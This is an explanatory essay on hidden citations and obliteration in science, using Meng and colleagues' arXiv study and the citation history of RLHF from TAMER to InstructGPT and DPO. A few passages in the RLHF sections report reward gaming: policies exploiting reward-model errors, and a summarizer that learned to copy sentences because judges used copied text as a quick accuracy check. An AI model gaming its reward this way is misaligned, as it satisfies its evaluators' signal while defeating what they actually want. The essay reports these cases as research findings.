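In the invented example, suppose that 30 of the 70 indirect citations were to a second paper by the idea's originator. If the researcher adds that paper to the source list, those 30 citations become explicit and the strict rate falls from 60% to 45%. The lenient rate stays at 25% because it depends only on whether the author cited anything. The lenient rate is therefore safer when experts disagree about where an idea came from.

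## Whether citation counts understate the most successful ideas most

A citation count depends on how many papers use an idea and on how many of those papers cite its source. If U papers use the idea and a share p of them cite the source work, the citation count C is

C = U × p

When the catchphrase appears in exactly the papers that use the idea, p is the citation rate per mention.

If every idea lost 40% of its references, every count would be too low, but the ideas would still rank in the right order. The order goes wrong when p, the share of an idea's users who cite its source, differs enough between ideas. An idea with 1,000 users, 30% of whom cite its source, gets 300 citations, while an idea with 400 users, 90% of whom cite its source, gets 360. The first idea has 2.5 times as many users, but ranks lower because its citation rate is only a third as high.

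The same arithmetic explains how citations of the focus-group textbooks could keep rising while their citation rate fell. The count falls only if p shrinks by a larger factor than U grows. If the number of users doubles, for example, p has to drop by more than half before citations decline.

Popular ideas almost always lose the most references in absolute numbers because they have more users. At a citation rate of 50%, an idea with 10,000 users loses 5,000 references and an idea with 100 users loses 50. Comparing their citation counts is still accurate, since one is 100 times the other. A more useful test is whether popular ideas lose a larger share of their references, which requires the citation rate, p, to fall as the number of users, U, rises.

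### Finding hundreds of catchphrases at once

Testing that claim requires citation rates for many ideas, and McCain's counts covered only a few. Meng and colleagues automated the count, using the full text of papers posted from August 1991 through January 2019 on arXiv, an online archive where physicists and computer scientists share their work. Most of their results concern 708,484 physics papers.

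Their method finds catchphrases and sources together, from the words that authors write just before a citation:

1. They took the 10,000 or so most-cited papers and collected the passages in which other authors cited each one. From each passage they kept the three phrases just before the citation, which gave 3.6 million pairs of a phrase and a cited paper.
2. A topic model, a statistical program that groups items that tend to occur together, sorted the pairs into 2,000 topics.
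3. They accepted a phrase as a catchphrase if at least 95% of its occurrences fell within one topic. "Quantum discord" passed easily, with 1,916 of its 1,919 occurrences in the same topic.
4. They accepted a paper as a source, which they call a foundational paper, if it accounted for at least 5% of the topic's occurrences. The 2001 paper on quantum discord accounted for 2,091 out of 9,742, or about 21%.
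5. They searched every physics paper for the catchphrases. A paper that used one and cited none of the topic's foundational papers counted as a hidden citation.

The high threshold for phrases and the low threshold for papers both reduce the number of hidden citations counted. The article reports 343 topics with at least one catchphrase and one foundational paper, but its supplement reports 353.

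To check the results, Meng and colleagues consulted two specialists, one in high-energy physics and one in quantum physics. Each looked at the catchphrases for ten randomly chosen topics and named the most fundamental paper for each. The model had found the specialist's choice for 18 of the 20 topics. One of its two misses was the 1971 paper that introduced NP-completeness, a standard way of classifying hard computational problems. With so few topics, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

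The specialists did not judge the other papers that the model had selected, and some of its matches are odd. One topic is the Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger state, a kind of quantum entanglement that those three physicists described in 1989. The only foundational paper the supplement lists for it dates from 2000 and has different authors, so an author who cites the 1989 work but not the later paper counts as having left out the source. "Rydberg state" is an old term in atomic physics, but the only foundational paper listed for it dates from 2001.

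Mismatches like these inflate the number of hidden citations, but another limitation lowers it. The model could not identify "Schrödinger equation" as a catchphrase because the references near the phrase now go to a great many recent papers instead of Schrödinger's 1926 article. The method works only if a fair number of authors still cite the source, so it misses the ideas that obliteration has affected most.

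### Hidden citations in physics

On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, so its citation count missed about half of the detectable credit. The gap was much larger for some papers. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, had 8.8 hidden citations for every explicit one, so only about one in ten papers that credited it included a reference to it. When Meng and colleagues counted both kinds of citation, the inflation paper rose from eighth place to first.

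A 1974 paper on grand unified theories, which merge three of the fundamental forces into one, had a ratio of 6.6. Some of that excess is probably because "grand unified theory" covers a family of theories and the 1974 paper proposed only one of them. An author who discusses another may have good reason to cite something else.

Meng and colleagues warn that their figures for individual papers are provisional. They counted hidden citations by topic, then divided them among each topic's foundational papers according to the model's estimate of how representative each paper was. For AdS/CFT, a correspondence between theories of gravity and quantum field theories, they split 13,447 hidden citations between two papers in a ratio of about 69 to 31.

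A typical topic also seems to lose much less than the average suggests. The line Meng and colleagues fitted to their data implies about 1,000 hidden citations for a topic with 5,000 explicit ones, a ratio of 0.2, and a ratio of about 0.35 for a topic with 500. The average of 0.98 is for papers rather than topics, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a minority of extreme cases pulls the average up. Meng and colleagues write in their abstract that hidden citations outnumber explicit ones for influential discoveries, which is true of inflation and AdS/CFT but apparently not of the typical topic in the study.

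### The decline over twenty years

Meng and colleagues could follow 127 topics from the beginning. In these topics, p fell by an average of about 20% (for example, from 50% to 40%) in the 20 years after the first foundational paper came out. This is the study's best evidence of obliteration because it compares each topic with its own past. A catchphrase that was always too broad would lower p in every year, but would not by itself make p fall over time.

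Ordinary ageing could explain some of the decline, since Meng and colleagues did not compare the foundational papers in their study to less famous papers of the same age. A growing preference for recent work is a less likely cause, at least in particle physics, where references were getting older.

Whatever its cause, a 20% drop in p is small compared with the growth in a successful idea's use. A 25% increase in use would cancel it, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Most ideas that become standard in a field gain far more users than that over two decades, so their citation counts would keep rising.

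Some hidden citations can't be the result of obliteration. Papers that announced the detection of gravitational waves in 2016 already had hidden citations by January 2019, which left little time for the discovery to become common knowledge and authors to stop citing it. The catchphrase for that topic is the name of the observatory, and an engineer who writes about the observatory's mirrors has no particular reason to cite the detection.

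Many papers that omit a source cite something close to it. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined in detail, about 60% of hidden citations were in papers that cited another paper that cited a foundational one. The exception was a survey of galaxies. For AdS/CFT, the most common substitute was a review co-written by people who had also written the foundational papers, so they still received some of the credit. For a method of simulating quantum systems, the most common substitutes were two books.

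When Meng and colleagues counted these one-step cases as credit to the source, the rate rose over time instead of declining. They concluded that authors increasingly divert credit to other works. This is plausible, but the measure would tend to rise anyway, because the number of papers that cite a source keeps growing and any reference list on the subject becomes more likely to contain one. McCain looked at the reference attached to the phrase, whereas Meng and colleagues accepted such a paper anywhere in the reference list. A physicist might mention AdS/CFT without a reference, cite a paper on black holes for some other reason, and still count as having credited the source indirectly.

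### Catchphrases that point to one source

Meng and colleagues conclude that a paper can gain hidden citations only if it and its catchphrase belong almost exclusively to each other, so that either one makes experts think of the other. To measure this, they calculated the entropy of each phrase w, which expresses how uncertain a reader would be about which paper d it points to:

S(d|w) = −Σ P(d|w) ln P(d|w)

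Here P(d|w) is the probability that the phrase accompanies a citation of paper d, and the sum is over all papers. The entropy was 4.07 for "quantum discord", which is the uncertainty of choosing among about 60 equally likely papers, and 6.73 for "quantum mechanics", which corresponds to about 840.

The method partly creates this condition, because it can detect a hidden citation only through a phrase that has passed the 95% test. An idea without an exclusive name might lose just as many references, but this method would miss them.

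Researchers other than a foundational paper's authors usually seem to supply its catchphrase. For 78.8% of the 880 foundational papers, no catchphrase appears in the title or abstract. Meng and colleagues obtained the full text of 435 of these papers, and the phrase appeared nowhere in 191 of them. Only about a quarter of the foundational papers have a catchphrase that includes a person's name, so an author who drops the reference usually leaves out the discoverer's name too. This makes the tacit credit Merton described harder to recognize.

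### Whether success lowers the citation rate

Meng and colleagues call hidden citations a "burden" of success, and they compared p with two measures of a topic's success, its number of mentions and its number of citations. Across topics, p fell as mentions rose, with a correlation of −0.611, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The pattern held in each of four journals, including *Nature*, so one journal's rules about references can't explain it. But the correlation between p and the number of citations was 0.016, which is effectively zero.

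Hidden citations also grew more slowly than explicit ones. They were roughly proportional to the number of explicit citations raised to the power 0.763, so a topic with ten times as many explicit citations had only about 5.8 times as many hidden ones. The most successful ideas therefore lose the largest share of their references if success is measured by mentions, but no larger a share than other ideas, and perhaps a smaller one, if it is measured by citations.

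Part of the conflict comes from how p is calculated. Mentions are its denominator, so anything that adds mentions without adding citations both makes a topic look more popular and lowers p. Suppose one idea has a precise name and another a vague one, and each has 500 real users, 300 of whom cite the source. The true citation rate is 60% for both. If another 500 papers use the vague name loosely, that idea appears to have 1,000 mentions and a citation rate of 30%, though its real users cite the source just as often. The 95% test should catch most vague names, but "Rydberg state" passed it.

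The selection of topics has a similar effect. The study could include an idea only if its foundational paper was among the 10,000 or so most-cited papers, so an idea with few mentions could qualify only if a large share of its users cited the source. If the cut-off were 100 citations, an idea with 200 users would need a citation rate of at least 50%, while an idea with 10,000 users would need only 1%. Among the ideas that qualified, p would tend to fall as mentions rose even if popularity had no effect on whether authors cite.

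The comparison with citations has the opposite bias. Citations are in the numerator of p, so if an idea draws more of them for a given number of users, its citation count and its citation rate both go up. This raises the correlation and could cancel a real decline in p among popular ideas, leaving it near zero. The exponent of 0.763 also has a margin of error of 0.208, so the true value could be as high as 0.97, which would mean that hidden citations grow almost in proportion to explicit ones.

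Age might also explain part of the correlation with mentions. Older topics have had longer to accumulate mentions, and their citation rates have had longer to fall.

More fundamentally, the study includes no unsuccessful ideas for comparison. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* treats obliteration as part of a broader pattern in which authors draw on more knowledge than they cite. Obscure works presumably lose citations this way too. But they have no catchphrase, so a search for catchphrases can't show whether they lose a smaller share of their citations than famous works do.

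Together, the results support a modest version of the claim. The citation rate probably falls as an idea spreads, since it fell over time within topics, but the correlation of −0.611 very likely exaggerates how much popularity matters.

Even taken at face value, the effect would seldom reverse a ranking. On the fitted line, the citation rate p falls by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in mentions. If an idea with 1,000 mentions has a citation rate of 60%, an idea with 10,000 mentions would have a rate of 33%, and their citation counts would be 600 and 3,300. The more popular idea would have only 5.5 times as many citations despite having ten times as many mentions, but it would still rank first. The ranking would reverse only if an idea lay well off the line, as inflation apparently does.

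### The Matthew effect and habitual citations

Fame can also bring a source more credit than it deserves. Merton described one form of this in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which he named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have much. Much of the evidence came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. Merton later acknowledged that he had relied on her material so heavily that she should have been named as a co-author.

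The Matthew effect is about people, but something similar can happen to papers. Once a paper is famous, authors may cite it out of habit, because everyone else in the field does. If H papers cite a source without having really used its idea, the count becomes

C = U × p + H

In the example at the start, 100 habitual citations would raise the popular idea's count from 300 to 400 and put it back ahead of the idea with 360. Habitual citations could therefore hide the effects of obliteration, or even outweigh them.

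Some evidence suggests that citations of famous papers become more perfunctory as the papers age. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (Lin, van Eck and colleagues, 2025) examined 883 papers from 2000 that each had at least 1,000 citations, using the full text of 220,335 papers that cited them up to 2016. Over that period, the share of citations in the opening third of the citing paper, where authors usually give background, rose from 36% to 56%. The share of citing papers that mentioned the famous paper more than once fell from 37% to 25%, and citing papers shared fewer references with it over time.

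Lin and colleagues interpret this as a shift from direct engagement to general or symbolic citation. We would expect such a shift if many of the papers had become concept symbols in Small's sense. An author might cite such a paper once in an introduction or leave it out, with little difference to the argument. But all 883 papers were highly cited, and there was no comparison group of ordinary papers of the same age, so age could explain the results at least as well as fame.

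*Status drives how we cite* (2020), a survey of citing authors, reports that 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence on their research choices. But citations of highly cited papers were about twice as likely to indicate a major influence, and citations of truly famous papers at least three times as likely. The analysis compared references cited by the same author, so the difference isn't due to some people giving higher ratings than others. Authors might still remember famous sources better, or prefer to name them as influences. Even so, the survey doesn't support the idea that famous papers owe an unusually large share of their citations to habit.

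These findings are compatible, because a famous paper's citations could become more perfunctory as it ages and still reflect more influence, on average, than an obscure paper's.

Another way to look for overstatement is to remove the unimportant references and see whether the rankings change. In *The backbone of science*, Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model read papers in five fields, including natural language processing, and pick out the references that mattered most to each paper. It kept roughly a fifth of the references. The most-cited papers stayed mostly the same, and the correlation between the original and reduced counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

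This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random selection gave similar results. When Jeong and colleagues kept the same number of references at random, the resulting citation counts correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with those based on the model's choices. A paper with 1,000 citations will usually stay ahead of one with 100 no matter which four-fifths of the references someone removes. The model was also inconsistent about individual references. Its selections under two similar prompts overlapped by only about 30% on average among papers for which it had chosen several. And because the method only removes references, it can't detect the ones that authors left out.

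Habitual citations probably make up for some of the missing references to well-known ideas. But none of these studies measured both errors for the same papers, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

### Computer science and alignment

Meng and colleagues also applied their method to computer science, where it identified 206 topics. The article describes the material as 818,311 full texts, but according to the supplement that total includes cited works. The researchers could search the text of 120,072 papers.

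One of the topics is deep reinforcement learning, which RLHF builds on and in which a neural network with many layers learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Meng and colleagues give a 2015 paper in *Nature* as its source and found a significant number of papers that used the phrase without citing that source. Some of those papers may have cited the same research group's 2013 preprint describing the method. Each of these would count as a hidden citation unless the model also accepted the preprint as a source.

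This result shows that AI researchers often omit the paper most closely associated with a technique, even when the paper is only a few years old. It doesn't show that they used to cite the paper and then stopped. The 20% decline over 20 years comes entirely from physics, and the data on deep reinforcement learning cover less than four years after the 2015 paper.

For alignment, the collection's main limitation is that it ends in January 2019, before RLHF was common in language models, so it can't show what happened to the references once the method became standard. It also leaves out forum posts and company reports that nobody put on arXiv.

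A newer collection would solve only part of the problem, because each alignment idea would still need an exclusive catchphrase. The program discarded single words, so it would have excluded "overoptimization" unless authors regularly used it in a longer phrase. "Goodhart's law" could have qualified, but only if at least 95% of its occurrences belonged to one topic.

A rising citation count for an alignment paper doesn't settle the question, because citations can rise while the share of uses that cite the paper falls. If the use of a method grows a hundredfold, yearly citations of its source fall only if that share drops below a hundredth of its earlier level.

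## Learning rewards from human preferences

Learning rewards from human preferences has spread the furthest of the three alignment ideas, so it has had the most opportunity to be used without citation. The method suits tasks in which people can recognize a good result but can't define one precisely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare short clips of behaviour and trained a neural network to infer the reward from their choices.

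### How the method works

Developers who apply the method to a language model usually start with one that has already learned from example answers. They then do three things:

1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Fit a reward model. Developers train a second network to give every answer a score, so that the answers people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected.
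3. Train the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for the system that acts, in this case the language model. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model saves labour. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than people have time to judge, but a network that has learned to predict their judgements can score as many answers as the algorithm needs. Developers ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people find it hard to give marks consistently. Christiano and colleagues noticed this with simulated robots, as did a later team at OpenAI with text.

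To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B when their scores are r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win.

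The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training then raises B's score and lowers A's. If both scores moved to 1.5, for example, the loss on that comparison would drop to 0.69. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict people's choices.

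When developers train the policy, they subtract a penalty from the reward model's score:

reward = r(answer) − β × ln[π(answer) ÷ π₀(answer)]

Here π(answer) is the probability that the policy writes the answer, π₀(answer) is the probability that the original model would write it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the original model to write an answer, that answer loses about 0.3 points. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that people judged, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on other text and a policy can learn to exploit the errors.

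### Paired comparisons before AI

The statistical part of the method is far older than the rest. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of a thing varies around some underlying value, so the proportion of judgements favouring one thing over another shows how far apart their values are. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version in a statistics journal that replaced Thurstone's bell curve with the simpler formula above.

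Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry for the formula, along with Elo's book on chess ratings and two works on the psychology of choice, but Thurstone is not in their reference list. Later papers have been less consistent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gave a version of the loss for choices among four answers without a reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave the two-answer version, also without a reference, though elsewhere it credited its approach to reward modelling to research on "learning to rank", which includes work on ordering search results. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about adapting language models to new languages, mentioned "the Bradley-Terry reward model" without a reference, an implicit citation.

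The Bradley–Terry formula is probably the part of the method that best fits Merton's description, because its content is common knowledge and readers can still identify its source from the name. The name doesn't point them to Thurstone. But people who use the formula have little reason to cite his different one from 1927, so his absence is better explained by how far back authors trace an idea than by obliteration.

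### TAMER and preference-based policy learning

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), an early system that learned a model of human reward. Authors often cite the version Knox and Stone published in 2009, but *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) lists a 2008 conference paper.

In TAMER, a person watches a program act and gives it positive or negative signals. According to *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019), the program allows for the delay in the person's reactions when it works out which action a signal refers to, learns to predict the signals, and then takes whichever action it expects to earn the most approval right away. It ignores later consequences because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already taken them into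 account. TAMER therefore had a reward model, but people trained it with ratings of single actions instead of comparisons.

The idea of learning from comparisons came from another group of researchers. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published "Preference-based policy learning", and in 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli described how to learn a policy from a person's choices between two trajectories, or sequences of actions.

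Christiano and colleagues acknowledged these debts in their section on related work. They wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour's group, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows Wilson's. They described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. Akrour's group had studied small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that the reward was a simple combination of features that a programmer chose in advance. Wilson and his co-authors had simulated the human judge. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks and real human judges, and they tested their method on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on video games in which the program saw only the screen.

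For a few years, other papers still acknowledged this history. The follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), cited Wilson's paper alongside the 2017 one for learning from trajectory preferences, and Knox and Stone for a related kind of feedback. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) described the 2017 and 2018 papers as extensions of earlier preference-based methods. Accounts of the method's origin seemed to change once it was applied to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that RLHF was "originally developed" for simple simulated robots and Atari games, and cited the 2017 and 2018 papers. Their account of the method's history mentions neither TAMER nor the work of Akrour and Wilson.

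This resembles what Merton called the palimpsestic syndrome, in which the author who passes on an idea gets the credit for it. The difference is that Christiano and colleagues named their predecessors, so anyone who read their paper could have traced the idea further back. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike also co-wrote the 2022 paper and certainly knew the earlier work. A more likely explanation is that readers interested in language models had little use for papers about small control problems.

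Surveys and textbooks still mention the older work. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) starts with TAMER and continues through preference-based reinforcement learning to RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls TAMER one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF, but calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference" and describes it as the work that introduced RLHF.

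TAMER and the papers by Akrour and Wilson don't qualify as obliterated under the three tests, at least among language model researchers. These researchers never cited them regularly, so citations couldn't have declined. The answer might be different in robotics, but that would need a separate count.

### The 2017 experiments

The experiments tested whether a program could learn a task when comparisons were its only information about the goal. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. They could also call it a tie or decline to compare. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The three parts of the method ran at the same time, so the reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the policy changed.

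On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program needed only 700 comparisons to do nearly as well as one given the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, it did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward favoured behaviour that usually leads to success. With 5,500 human comparisons, results varied across seven Atari games. The program never got past the first level of *Qbert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, it beat a standard algorithm given the score, because the judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

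Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. According to the paper's conference abstract, human feedback covered about 0.1% of the program's interactions with its environment. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing, so further savings on human feedback would hardly matter.

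The human evidence was thin in places. Each robotics result with human judges came from a single run, and one of the researchers did the judging for two of the eight tasks. The researchers also judged the backflips and the other new behaviours. But the purpose was to show that the method could work at this scale, and one run is enough for that.

One test showed why the comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start, a program playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

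### From games to language models

Ziegler and colleagues, who also worked at OpenAI, applied the method in 2019 to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Judges chose which of four continuations of a passage was the most positive or the most vividly descriptive. People preferred the text of a model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original model's text 86% of the time. Lambert observes that their paper established much of the vocabulary researchers still use.

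Summarizing was harder, and after judges had made 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The judges preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that judges were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and that the model had learned to exploit this. The judges and the researchers also disagreed about quality, choosing the same answer out of four only 46% of the time on one summarizing task, compared with 25% for random guessing.

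Stiennon and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by training the judges carefully and staying in regular contact with them. Judges then agreed with researchers on 77% of paired comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Guessing would have given 50%. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on these comparisons, wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explained part of the advantage. For the largest model trained on comparisons, with 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the lead over an imitation-only model of the same size. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the original posters' about 65% of the time.

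Ouyang and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might ask for, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, using prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

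Later in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and announced that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data. The InstructGPT paper, rather than the 2017 one, was therefore the obvious paper to read and cite on how ChatGPT worked.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, then found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with the penalized reward that developers already used. For any reward function r, the policy that does best under it is

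π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is a number, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(answer) = β × ln[π(answer) ÷ π₀(answer)] + β × ln Z

Calculating Z is impractical, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

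loss = −ln σ(β × ln[π(w) ÷ π₀(w)] − β × ln[π(l) ÷ π₀(l)])

Here w is the answer the person preferred, l is the one they rejected, and σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, direct preference optimization, or DPO, did at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

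### Preference training in 2026

Developers still rely on preference training, but it is now only one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert, writing in February 2026, divides post-training into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning uses example answers to teach a model to answer questions in the right format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF and DPO, mainly shapes style and subtler qualities that are hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

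In early 2023, RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training. Lambert writes that most of the innovation is now in verifiable rewards. But RLHF remains the dominant method within preference fine-tuning, and Lambert lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models whose developers have used it. Other language models now supply many of the judgements that people used to make. AI companies also use preference training to give a model a particular character or to fit it to a product.

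So developers haven't abandoned the idea, and any fall in how often they cite its source would need another explanation. But Lambert also notes that people use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods. Some authors who write "RLHF" may have used DPO, for which the proper reference is Rafailov and colleagues. A search for the term could therefore count some papers as omitting the 2017 source when they had no particular need to cite it.

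### Where the credit goes

Authors have credited the method to different sources, depending on when they wrote and which part they needed:

| Work | Year | Main sources it credits for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | The 2017 paper for asking people to choose; work by Jaques and colleagues for the penalty |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Ziegler and colleagues, and another 2019 paper on summarizing |
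| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | The 2017 paper and Stiennon and colleagues for RLHF |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2023 | The 2017 paper for learning from preferences; Ziegler and colleagues for the procedure |
| *InstructionCP* | 2024 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Lambert | 2026 | The 2017 paper, with TAMER as a forerunner |

*InstructionCP* is the clearest example of credit moving to a later paper. It states that Ouyang and colleagues "formally outlined the RLHF algorithm" and then describes the sequence of example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning. In McCain's terms, this is an indirect citation, and a reader could trace it to the 2017 paper in one step. The attribution is also partly accurate, because InstructGPT did make that sequence famous for general-purpose language models.

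Roboticists seem to have credited the original sources more often. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for preference-based reinforcement learning, credited the framework to the 2017 paper and cited earlier work for the idea of learning a reward from preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a presentation of the 2017 paper for a robot learning course at the University of Texas, Munje (2023) listed one of Akrour's papers as prior work.

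These examples are a handful of papers out of thousands, so they can't establish a citation rate. Overall citation figures instead suggest that the 2017 paper is far too prominent to call obliterated. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranked it fifteenth in influence among papers from NeurIPS 2017, one of the main machine learning conferences. The March 2026 ranking is based on citations in research papers and granted patents.

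Citation totals for InstructGPT are larger but unreliable. One online listing shows 19,484 citations for the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, while another shows 4,260. Neither listing is dated. The gap probably reflects differences in what each index covers, whether it combines the preprint with the conference version, and when somebody copied the number. Subtracting the 2017 paper's total from either figure would not measure diverted credit, because authors also cite InstructGPT as a model they tested, as a source of findings about truthfulness, or as an example of instruction-following, and none of these is a citation for the idea of learning from preferences.

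Both readings could be correct, because the claim that credit has moved is about the citation rate, while the paper's high ranking reflects its citation count. On present evidence, the 2017 paper has not been obliterated. Leading papers and the main textbook still name it, so specialists still associate it with the idea. Some users of RLHF quite likely now cite InstructGPT alone or nothing, but that is a guess until someone counts them by year.

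A count based only on the catchphrase "RLHF" would miss many authors who used an older name. The title of the 2017 paper refers to "human preferences", and Lambert recalls that in the early days people regularly called the method "reinforcement learning from human preferences". Authors who used that name are the most likely to have cited the 2017 paper, since there was little else to cite. Without them, the count would start too late to show a decline in citation, as McCain's counts for bounded rationality may have done. Searching for both names would help.

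Whatever the rate turns out to be, Christiano and Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, have lost less credit than its citation count might suggest. Christiano also co-wrote the 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers, and Leike co-wrote the 2022 paper. Much of the credit has moved from one of their publications to another, as it did for the physicists whose review article took citations from their own earlier papers. Knox, Stone, Akrour and Wilson wrote none of the later papers, so they get no credit when someone cites InstructGPT.

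### Alignment, robotics or both

RLHF could be credited to robotics and machine learning rather than alignment research, whichever paper gets the credit. Nearly all the earlier work that the 2017 paper says it builds on comes from those two fields. The conference page for Christiano and colleagues gives the keywords as robotics, reinforcement learning, decision and control, game playing, and ranking and preference learning, none of which concerns safety. One reviewer, whose comments NIPS (2017) published, discussed the paper as a reinforcement learning technique with good experiments and little theory.

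Further evidence comes from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which grouped papers by their citations of one another and looked for groups relevant to safety. It found three groups on reward learning, with about 4,000 papers in total, all within research on human–robot interaction. The most-cited works in them dated from 2000 to 2009. Toner and Acharya concluded that reward learning was an awkward fit with AI safety, because much of the work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They also warned that some papers combining reward learning with deep reinforcement learning might be in other groups, which probably include the 2017 paper and its successors. Their results therefore describe the older tradition better than the line of work that led to ChatGPT.

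People who consider RLHF an alignment idea can cite its developers' motives. Christiano and colleagues opened their paper with concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misalignment partly motivated their work, and OpenAI's alignment team produced InstructGPT. These motives don't make the method new, since the same algorithm would work just as well for someone who only wanted a better summarizer, but they do seem to have influenced which problem the researchers chose. They wanted a method that non-experts could use to supervise large systems on tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate, which earlier methods could not yet do.

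Other researchers were also training language systems on human judgements, for reasons other than alignment. Ziegler and colleagues cite 2018 work that used human ratings to improve machine translation, and a 2019 paper in which Böhm and colleagues independently learned a reward for summarizing from human judgements. Somebody would probably have trained a large language model this way soon, even if no one at OpenAI had worried about alignment.

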